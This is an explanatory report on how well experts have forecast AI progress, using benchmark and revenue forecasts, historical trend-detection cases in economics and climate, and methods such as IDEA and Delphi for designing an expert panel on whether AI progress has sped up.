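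Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually bullish. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most found the survey through the AI Digest's own newsletter and social media posts. Their long-term expectations had little to do with how accurately they forecast the next year's benchmark scores. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

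Forecasters also judged their own uncertainty well on the five benchmarks. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of those ranges did. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling from the correct start of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

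### Halfway between two rates

In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panelist, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

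His own record was mixed. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025. He later forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, which means a doubling every 4.2 months from LEAP's baseline, close to the new rate. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range or on course to be, and in the other two he greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

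Todd attributes his early misses to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He often put his forecasts about halfway between that rate and the slower one before it.

Suppose the horizon is one hour. After a year it would be 3.3 hours at the old rate and 8 hours at the new one. A forecast halfway between them, counted in doublings, would be 5.1 hours. That is 36 percent too low if the fast rate continues and 56 percent too high if the old rate returns. The forecast is almost certain to be wrong, but by less than one that assumed the wrong rate, which would be off by a factor of 2.4. A forecaster who hedges this way on every question will miss them all in the same direction, even without believing that the speed-up was noise.

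The hedge explains only part of Todd's error on FrontierMath. He also says he had not appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will underestimate future scores on a test where scores have only just begun to climb.

In his view, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Leaders' forecasts are harder to check than a panel's because leaders seldom say how their predictions should be tested. For example, a list from the Forecasting Research Institute includes Elon Musk's prediction in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. That prediction could be slightly early or badly wrong, depending on what Musk meant.

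*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is a better test of optimistic forecasts because it gives numbers for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened. They estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 75 percent, events that the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months. Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

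### The 2054 forecast for mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that in ESPAI's December 2024 round, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 as the most important in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

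LEAP's experts came closer when they considered a similar question in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. These forecasts imply a chance of roughly 4 to 7% each year, with no sharp rise. If the solution holds, it came about a year after the survey, and the panel's forecasts implied about a 5% chance of one by then.

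Some forecasters who gave low chances argued that the problems need new concepts, not just skilful use of known techniques. Others pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so they were partly forecasting how slowly a committee would act. Those who gave high chances often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that he thought his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as company talk. His estimate of the timing was fairly accurate, as a solution appeared about two months later than he had predicted.

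### Are experts simply too slow?

The record supports shifting any expert forecast earlier, but less strongly than the number of misses suggests.

FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all depend on the same few models and on whether the fast rate continued. If experts had no bias and five questions were independent, all five would come out faster than the median forecast only 3 percent of the time. If a single cause decided all five, it would happen half the time. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that *n* related ones are worth:

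*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.6, ten questions are worth about 1.6.

The timing of the scoring also exaggerates the bias. Results in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The experts' 2030 forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro have already proved too low. On the AI Digest's benchmarks, where every forecast came due on the same day, the median forecast was close to the actual result.

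Forecasting organisations also prefer questions with a clear answer, so they tend to ask about benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly cover the machine-gradable tasks that companies focus their training on and, as Naam points out, leave out much of the messiness of real work.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a different record from benchmark forecasts. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and there have been none. The AI Digest's forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

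Forecasters underestimated the share of work that would be done with AI by the end of 2025, but overestimated how fast it would grow. Todd reports that most expected 4 percent, and the figure was 5.7 percent. LEAP had shown its panelists a baseline of 2 percent for late 2024, so they expected the share to double. Researchers later revised that baseline to about 4.1 percent, which means the share grew by about 40 percent.

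The best evidence that forecasters persistently underestimate AI progress comes from an earlier period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simple algorithms, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU. They made those forecasts two years before AI progress sped up in 2024, so doubts about whether the speed-up would last can't explain the underestimates.

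Because panel forecasts were too low in two separate periods, it is reasonable to adjust them upward for benchmark scores a year or so ahead. The case for adjusting forecasts for 2028 is much weaker. Someone who expects fast growth to fade will be wrong every year until it does, so repeated misses show only that it hasn't faded yet.

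## How well have experts told trends from short-run variation in other fields?

Economists took years to accept that US productivity growth had slowed in the 1970s and, later, that it had picked up in the 1990s. In 2021 most of them expected a rise in inflation to pass quickly, but inflation climbed for another year. After 1998 many observers made the opposite mistake, taking an ordinary slow spell in the rise of global surface temperature for a halt in warming.

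### US productivity growth

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew in the United States by about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 percent in the 1970s and nearly 3 percent again from the late 1990s. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) examined what forecasters had published at the time.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put the long-run rate at 2.8 percent in 1970. It lowered the figure to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Academic economists began to agree only in the late 1970s that there had been a slowdown.

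Forecasters took about as long to recognize the pick-up of the 1990s. Economists later dated it to the middle of the decade, but forecasters' long-run estimates hardly moved until 1999 and then jumped. The table gives each forecaster's long-run rate, in percent a year, as published early in the year shown.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
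| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (mean) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The official statistics caused part of the delay. In January 1997 they showed productivity growing by 0.2 percent in 1995 and 0.7 percent in 1996. This looked like a slowdown, so even a forecaster who read the figures correctly would have missed the pick-up. By January 2000 statisticians had revised the figures to 1.0 and 2.7 percent, partly because they had changed how they measured national output.

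Shifts in productivity growth are less obvious in hindsight than one might expect. Edge and colleagues ran a standard test for a single change in the growth rate on about half a century of data for nonfarm businesses. A series whose trend never changed would give a result as strong as theirs about one time in ten. Productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s, after the pick-up had been recognised.

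### A rule for learning about a changed trend

A productivity forecaster gets one new annual figure each year and has to decide how much of any surprise reflects a new trend. Edge and colleagues use a simple form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise. Someone with a gain of 0 never changes their estimate, and someone with a gain of 1 takes each year's figure as the new trend.

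The best gain depends on how much the trend itself tends to move, compared with how much growth fluctuates around it. If *φ* is the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the fluctuations, the gain is

*λ* = (*φ*/2) × (√(1 + 4/*φ*) − 1)

In this model, a fluctuation permanently raises or lowers the level of productivity but leaves later growth unchanged. The rule therefore attributes part of every surprise to a one-off shift in the level and the rest to a lasting change in the trend.

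Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 for annual data, based on an earlier estimate by other economists. That gain implies a *φ* of about 0.015, so the trend typically moves in a year by about an eighth as much as growth fluctuates around it. With that much noise, the rule treats nearly nine tenths of any surprise as a jump.

Suppose the old estimate is 1.5 percent and growth comes in at 4 percent. The surprise is 2.5 points, and 0.115 times 2.5 is 0.29, so the new estimate is 1.79 percent. If growth is 1 percent the next year, the surprise is −0.79 points and the estimate falls to 1.70 percent. The table continues this example, in which the trend has risen to 3 percent, and adds a case in which it has stayed at 1.5 percent. The growth figures are invented, and their average in each case equals the trend.

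| Year | Growth, trend now 3 | Estimate, gain 0.115 | Estimate, gain 0.5 | Growth, trend still 1.5 | Estimate, gain 0.115 | Estimate, gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.79 | 2.75 | 4.0 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.90 | 2.69 | 0.0 | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.09 | 3.09 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.16 |

The two cases are identical after one year. The forecaster with the high gain gets close to the truth in the first case. In the second, they believe after one year that the trend has almost doubled, and after three that it has almost halved. The low gain has a smaller average squared error over the four years unless the chance of a real rise was above about 35%. The United States had two shifts of roughly this size in half a century, so the chance in any given year was much lower than that.

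Because the gain is low, forecasts adjust slowly after a real shift. They take nearly six years to close half the gap and about 19 years to close nine tenths of it, and until then most errors fall on the same side. We should therefore expect a sensible forecaster to make a long run of misses in one direction after a rare change.

When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the figures available at the time, its results closely matched the published estimates, including their dips in 1997 and 2002. A gain of about 0.10 best fitted the professional forecasters' estimates. A gain of 0.22 would have raised the estimate by 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004, whereas the actual rise was about one point.

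So forecasters revised their views at about the speed the rule recommends, whether or not any of them used it. That makes their slowness defensible, but it doesn't prove the speed was right. Estimates of the gain are very imprecise even with decades of data, and one 90% confidence interval includes a gain of zero, which would mean the trend never changes.

### Inflation in 2021

The US Federal Reserve first described rising inflation as "transitory" in its policy statement of April 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Most economists agreed. SIFMA's *US Economic Survey, Mid-Year 2021* (2021) reports that 88 percent of the chief economists it polled in May and June, mostly from large banks, also considered the rise transitory. The Japan Times (2021) reports that Reuters polls of nearly 500 economists in July found the same view of inflation in the world's main economies.

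The Fed's policymakers and professional forecasters both had a median forecast of 2.2 percent inflation for 2022, according to *Review and Outlook*, a speech by the Fed's then chair (Powell, 2024). Inflation passed 6 percent early that year and peaked at 7.1 percent in June.

The 88 percent figure makes the economists look more confident than they were. When SIFMA asked them for the probability of structurally higher inflation over the long run, 38 percent said between 15% and 25%, and another 25 percent said between 25% and 50%. An economist could call the inflation transitory and still see a 30% chance of being wrong.

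In June 2021, the Kent Clark Center asked its fixed panel of 43 leading US economists whether US fiscal and monetary policy posed "a serious risk of prolonged higher inflation". Their answers were far more divided than those in the other polls. Weighted by confidence, 33 percent agreed, 36 percent were uncertain and 30 percent disagreed. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since an economist can see a serious risk of something and still think it unlikely. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago agreed with the statement but stressed that it was very uncertain whether the risk would materialise. Two other panellists complained that "serious" and "prolonged" were too strong.

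Experts changed their minds once the data changed. Monthly core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell every month from April to September 2021, as the transitory view predicted, but jumped in October. When the Kent Clark Center repeated its question in November, 53 percent agreed and 13 percent disagreed, while the uncertain share had barely changed.

#### A word without a deadline

In July 2021 a reporter asked Federal Reserve Chair Powell what "transitory" meant. According to the Fed's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2021), he said that prices would not come back down but would stop rising so fast, and that the episode would have no lasting effect on inflation. Asked when anyone would know whether he was right, he said he expected it would not take long but added, "I don't want to put a number on it."

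In November 2021, Senator Pat Toomey asked Fed Chair Jerome Powell how long inflation had to stay above target before the Fed stopped calling it transitory. Powell replied that the word meant different things to different people and that it was probably time to retire it (Roll Call, 2021). Many people had understood it to mean short-lived, but under the Fed's meaning, inflation could stay high for several years and still count as transitory.

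After inflation fell, economists still disagreed about whether it had been transitory. Stiglitz (2023) declared that the transitory side had won. AIER, an economic research institute, replied that by this standard even the inflation of the 1970s was transitory, since it also ended. Econlib proposed ignoring how long inflation lasted and calling it transitory if wage growth had not changed. Each of these tests is a reasonable reading of the original claim.

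| Test of "transitory" | Result |
|---|---|
| Inflation in 2022 is close to the forecast of 2.2 percent | Failed |
| Inflation is back at 2 percent within two years | Failed |
| Most of the rise is gone in a little over three years | Passed, with inflation at 2.5 percent by June 2024 |
| Inflation fades without action by the Fed | Nobody can tell, because the Fed raised interest rates by 5.25 percentage points |

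The last row shows why it is hard to test any forecast that people act on. Star Tribune's *Inflation was tamed, not 'transitory'* argues that such a large rise in interest rates must have had some effect, so the fall in inflation can't show that inflation would have faded by itself.

Specific forecasts are easier to grade. In EPI's *A retrospective look at inflation*, an economist says he was unambiguously wrong to predict that the burst of inflation would be short and narrow, but right that inflation could fall without higher unemployment.

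The argument has since started again. Richter (2026), in *Inflation Refuses to Go Back into the Bottle*, points out that inflation has been above 2 percent since March 2021 and was 3.8 percent in October 2026. Some policymakers regard the effects of tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others fear they are becoming persistent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

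### Surface warming after 1998

The Earth's surface warmed more slowly in the years after 1998 than in the decade before. Commentators claimed that global warming had stopped, and climate scientists adopted a milder version of the idea. By 2014 they had published more than 40 articles on the "pause" or "hiatus", most of which treated it as needing explanation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called the slower warming of 1998–2012 a "hiatus", and the German government objected that a slower rise is not an interruption.

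Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2016), in *The "Pause" in Global Warming*, calculated the surface temperature trend for every 15-year window between 1970 and 2014 and found warming in all 31. The rate was 0.31°C per decade in the window centred on 1999 and 0.11°C in the one centred on 2005, compared with about 0.17°C over the whole period. The slow spell was less unusual than the fast one before it in three of four temperature datasets, and about equally unusual in the fourth. Six times since 1970, an analyst looking back over 15 years of NASA's figures would have found no statistically significant warming. Each time, the trend would have become significant once the analyst included a few more years.

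#### Judging the chart without the label

People's beliefs about the climate may influence what they see in a temperature chart. A blind test removes that influence by labeling the same numbers as something other than temperatures.

In a 2011 experiment, Lewandowsky showed members of the public a graph of temperatures up to 2009 and asked them to extend it. Some saw it labelled as temperature, others as a share price. Both groups continued the line upward at about the same slope, but drew it lower than a straight continuation of the long-run trend. Psychologists call this common habit trend damping.

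Lewandowsky and colleagues then tested 25 economists, all with at least a master's degree and most with five or more years of experience. The economists saw temperature data up to 2010 labelled as "world agricultural output", together with a claim by a "Mr. X" that growth in output had stopped in 1998. The researchers had adapted this claim from a well-known climate sceptic's statement about warming. The economists rated six statements on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

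| Statement | Economists who agreed |
|---|---|
| The data confirm the claim | 36% |
| The data contradict the claim | 68% |
| The claim is misleading | 76% |
| The claim is ill-informed | 76% |
| If not incompetent, the claim is fraudulent | 64% |
| The claim fits the data in a narrow sense, but output is still growing | 52% |

On the last two statements, the average answer was too close to the middle of the scale to count as agreement or disagreement. A later study by Lewandowsky and others gave economists and statisticians several more disguised claims, including one that presented shrinking Arctic sea ice as the falling profits of a fictional company. The experts again found the sceptics' claims misleading and incompatible with the data, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*.

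These results are weaker evidence about slowdowns than about halts. Mr. X claimed that growth had stopped, and an economist could reject that while thinking that it had slowed. The researchers make the same distinction in RealClimate (2015), where they address only whether there was a pause. The new label wasn't fully neutral either, because economists know that farm output usually grows. The study also had no comparison group of economists who saw the real label, so it can't show how much the label affected economists' answers.

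Later temperatures were more conclusive than the test. Any slowdown in surface warming had ended by 2016, as Skeptical Science noted when it reported the second study.

### What carries over to AI

Forecasters of productivity and inflation kept predicting something close to the old rate for too long, while the people who announced a pause in warming abandoned the old rate too soon. These cases are not a basis for estimating the odds for AI, because they are well known for how many people got them wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the apparent changes in trend that experts judged correctly.

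The learning rule is more useful, because it shows when slow revision is justified. In the productivity data, a typical year's fluctuation was about as large as the shifts forecasters were trying to detect. Scores on the ECI are much less noisy. Record-setting models lie about 1.2 points from their trend line, so the change between two records a year apart has an error of about 1.7 points if the two errors are independent. The rise from 6 to 14 points a year in 2024 was almost five times that error. A gain of 0.115 would therefore have been far too low, and noise can't fully justify the slow revision of AI forecasts as it does for productivity forecasts. Trend damping may explain some of the slowness.

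But nobody knows the right gain for AI. It depends on how often the rate of progress shifts, and AI researchers have seen only one or two shifts in a series that begins in 2022. Economists couldn't estimate the gain precisely with ten times as many years of data. The rule also treats every change in the trend as permanent until the next one. A forecaster can use it to decide how quickly to accept that progress is faster, but it can't represent a speed-up that is bound to fade after three years.

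Scores can also be revised later, as productivity figures were, and as METR's time horizons were when METR enlarged its test set. Anyone grading an expert's judgment about AI should therefore use the figures available when the expert made it.

The warming record let researchers compare the slow spell with earlier ones, but its 45 years contain only three separate 15-year windows, hardly more than the two separate two-year windows in the ECI. The good reason to expect a return to the old warming rate came from physics. Greenhouse gases were still accumulating, and climate models produced slow spells much like the observed one. No comparable theory predicts how large the ordinary fluctuations in AI progress should be, and whatever drove the earlier rate of progress may have changed.

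A dispute like the one over inflation could easily arise over AI. If companies or governments become convinced that the speed-up is lasting and slow development down, progress may return to its old rate. People who expected the speed-up to fade will then appear to have been right, and no later measurement will show whether it would have lasted if nobody had intervened.

Blind labelling could help separate what experts see in the chart from what they believe about AI. Researchers could rescale the ECI scores, present them to statisticians as the yield of an industrial process and ask whether the rate had changed. A second group, chosen at random, would see the real label. Both groups should also see artificial series whose trend never changed, to measure how often they report a change that isn't there. If the people who know the chart is about AI see a bend much more often, their beliefs about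 AI are affecting how they read it. They could still be right, because knowing what caused a bend is a good reason to interpret it differently.

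## How should the question be put to a panel?

The question "Is the recent speed-up a trend or noise?" will produce answers that are hard to interpret. A respondent who expects a one-off jump has no option that fits, and one who expects another fast year and then a slowdown could choose either, because the question doesn't specify a period.

The forced choice also doesn't record how sure people are. Suppose twelve members of a twenty-person panel give a lasting trend a 55% chance and the other eight give it 5%. "Trend" wins twelve to eight, although the average probability is only 35%. If all twenty had said 55%, the vote would be unanimous and would look like near certainty.

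### How far wording can move the answers

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks, and 774 when machines would be able to do all occupations. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

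Several differences between the questions might explain the later dates for occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

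Asking for a year instead of a probability had a large effect too. Half the respondents estimated the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away by the first method and 17 by the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern among researchers surveyed in 2019, whose timelines were 57% shorter when the question asked for years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate. But even 34 years was less than the combined estimate of 37 from the 2022 round, so a panel that keeps its wording fixed can detect a change of opinion even if the estimated number of years is unreliable.

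Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend exact definitions and balanced wording, without emotive terms. They cite a 1940 survey in which 96 percent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 percent did when the question mentioned allowing radicals to hold meetings. "Noise" is also mildly loaded, since it suggests that anyone impressed by the scores is mistaken.

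### A specimen questionnaire

This sample question uses the public ECI because outsiders can check it, and because Epoch AI fitted the trend line in September, before the high scores of November. The question can't test METR's finding about Anthropic, which rests partly on unreleased models.

*Definitions.* The "best score" is the highest ECI score that Epoch AI has published for any publicly released model by the date in question. The "old line" is the straight line through the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, which rises 14 points a year. On 9 November 2026, the best score was 174 and the old line was at 168. If Epoch AI rescales the index, the organisers will refit the line to the same 13 models and move the thresholds to match. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, any open questions are void.

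*Question 1.* What probability do you give to each outcome on each date? Each row must add up to 100%.

| Date | Near or below the old line | Above it, but with slower growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Below 180 | 180 to below 188 | 188 or more |
| 1 January 2028 | Below 187 | 187 to below 198 | 198 or more |
| 1 January 2029 | Below 201 | 201 to below 219 | 219 or more |

*Question 2.* What will the best score be on 1 January 2029? First give the score you think the result has a 10% chance of falling below. Then give the score you think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Finally, give the score you think it is equally likely to be above or below.

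*Question 3.* What is one thing you could observe by 1 July 2027 that would change your probability of a best score of 219 or more on 1 January 2029 by at least 15 percentage points? How likely are you to observe it? What would your probability be if you did, and if you didn't?

*Question 4.* What are the main reasons for your answers? What do you think caused the recent rise in scores, and how long can that cause last? What is the best reason to think you are wrong?

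#### How the questions work

The dates in question 1 are 6, 12 and 24 months after the start of 2027. The lower thresholds are three points above the old trend line, to leave room for ordinary scatter. Reaching the upper thresholds would require an average gain of about 21 points a year from November 2026, halfway between the old annual rate of 14 and the annual rate of 28 seen between June and November. The next table shows the scores expected under each of the four hypotheses.

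| What happens after November 2026 | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to 28 points a year | 192 | 206 | 234 |
| 28 points a year for ten months, then 14 | 192 | 202 | 216 |
| One-off jump, then 14 points a year | 183 | 190 | 204 |
| The November lead was an error or soon fades | 177 | 184 | 198 |

A lasting change falls in the "fast growth" column on all three dates, while the temporary speed-up drops out of it by 2029. Experts can therefore express a belief in a temporary speed-up without choosing that label. If someone gives "fast growth" a 50% chance for January 2028 and 30% for January 2029, their answers imply at least a 20% chance that scores will meet the first threshold and then miss the second.

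The thresholds don't separate every possible path. A gain of 31 points by January 2028 followed by a year at the old rate would also reach 219. Organisers who want to know about growth in 2028 alone should add a question about it.

Question 2 asks for the low and high scores first because people who start with a middle value tend to stay too close to it, and most people's ranges are already too narrow. The IDEA protocol, described in the next part of this section, uses another method to reduce overconfidence. Participants give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, then state how confident they are that the truth lies between the bounds. The organisers then rescale each range to 80% confidence. Someone with a best estimate of 210, bounds of 200 and 225 and 70% confidence would get a range of about 199 to 227, because the distance from the best estimate to each bound is multiplied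 by 80/70. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) note in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that this format leaves open whether a best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value. Asking for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles avoids that ambiguity.

Overlapping questions let organisers catch contradictions. An expert who gives a score of 219 or more a 40% chance in question 1 can't consistently give 215 as the 90th percentile in question 2, because that leaves only a 10% chance of a score above 215. Question 3 can also be checked against question 1. If the expert thinks the observation has a 30% chance of occurring and would then raise the 40% to 70%, the probability has to fall to about 27% if it doesn't occur, because 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 27 is about 40. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to show experts such contradictions and let them decide which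 answer to change.

People who have to act on the forecast also need answers to questions 3 and 4. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that a probability is of little use to them unless they also know the reasons for it and what would raise or lower it.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and panelists whose answers fall outside that range may have to explain why. Everyone then answers again. The process usually stops after two or three rounds, when the answers have settled, and the group's forecast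 is the average or median of the last round's answers.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private judgments but ends with one the group agrees on. The European Food Safety Authority describes the method in *Dietary reference values for sodium*. Each expert first gives a full probability distribution. With a moderator, the group discusses the distributions and the reasons for them, and then agrees on what an impartial expert could reasonably believe after hearing the discussion. The agreed judgment need not match any member's own view.

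IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, see everyone's anonymised answers, discuss them, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends removing names from the charts so that seniority and reputation have less influence.

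| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Usually two or three | Two | Two |
| Contact between experts | Written feedback through a facilitator | Moderated discussion | Moderated discussion, live or in writing |
| Anonymity | Throughout | Private first answers, open discussion | Anonymous estimates, even if the discussion is open |
| Final answer | Average or median of the last round | One distribution agreed by the group | Average of the second estimates |

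Another method, Cooke's, weights experts by how well they do on test questions, as *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes.

SHELF suits organisers who need a single distribution for a model, but it is a poor choice for this topic. Experts disagree about what caused the speed-up, and an agreed distribution would hide how many held each view. IDEA keeps each expert's answer separate and lets the experts question each other's reasons. It is also easy to run. Hemming and colleagues used a conference call, email and forms, and finished in five weeks.

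Organisers also have to decide how much background to provide. *Pain score distribution*, a SHELF study of elbow surgery, gave experts training and a dossier of the published evidence, including a warning that much of it had a high risk of bias. Hemming and colleagues gave past data only where a question was unclear without it, because background information can steer people towards a particular number. For AI, a dossier seems worth that risk, since many outside researchers won't know the recent scores. It should show the ECI since 2023, because a chart that starts in June 2026 would make fast growth look normal.

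### Does a second round make forecasts more accurate?

Experts' answers generally move closer together from one round to the next, but they could be converging on a wrong answer. To find out whether accuracy improves, researchers have to compare the answers with what happened.

Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi did better than a first round or an average of people who never interacted, two in which it did worse and two with no substantial difference. But only five of the twelve found a significant gain, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another of the twelve, a second round improved forecasts of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would. The specimen's first question is closer to asking whether something will happen than when.

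The feedback panelists get between rounds seems to matter. In some experiments, people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as people who had seen the group's average. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment compared giving people no feedback, the group's average, or the group's reasons. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. Showing panelists only an average may therefore bring their forecasts closer together without making them much more accurate.

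Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later score. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The typical person changed only three best estimates, which is evidence against strong pressure to conform. The groups improved less than the individuals. Six of the eight became slightly more accurate, but when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The groups' 80% ranges contained the outcome 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

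The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come simply from participants reconsidering their answers. Some of the largest individual gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant mistook a question about the number of starfish per survey tow for one about coral cover and answered 60, then changed the answer to 0.6. The correct figure was 0.14. Two of the 14 questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them.

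A panel on AI progress should hold a second round, mainly to find such misunderstandings and exchange reasons. It should keep both sets of answers and score them in July 2027. If the second set is closer together but no more accurate, the discussion produced only agreement. A larger panel could also ask some randomly chosen members to answer again before they see anyone else's answers.

### Who should be on the panel?

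Experience and reputation are poor guides to who will forecast well. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. Peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. They recommended more than twice as many men as women, but the men's 80% ranges contained the outcome only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's. Organisers who fill a panel only through recommendations may therefore miss some of the best forecasters.

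Small groups are enough if their members know different things. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities. Hemming and colleagues found that combining the judgments of all 58 participants gave no better results than the average group of five to nine, and suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people to allow for dropouts. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found no effect of group size on how much people improved their forecasts after seeing others' opinions.

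Employees of the leading AI companies should have some of the places on the panel, because they know about unreleased models and planned training runs. But many also own shares whose value depends on what investors believe about the pace of progress. This could bias them in either direction, since fast progress attracts investors but may also attract regulators. They may also influence the outcome, because a company can release a model just before or just after a deadline. And they can't share their best evidence, which makes a round in which panelists exchange reasons less useful.

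Outside researchers can speak more freely but have seen less. Some have also publicly predicted a slowdown or an intelligence explosion, so they have a reputation to protect. Superforecasters usually have less at stake, but they have underestimated AI benchmark scores even more than specialists have. A panel of 10 to 12 might therefore have three or four people from each of these groups.

Panellists should declare their employer, relevant investments, and any public forecasts on the subject. They should also mark answers that depend on confidential information. The organisers can then calculate the result with and without company employees. A large difference could mean either that the employees know more or that they are biased, and the scores in July 2027 would give a first indication of which is true.

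### AI systems as panelists

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

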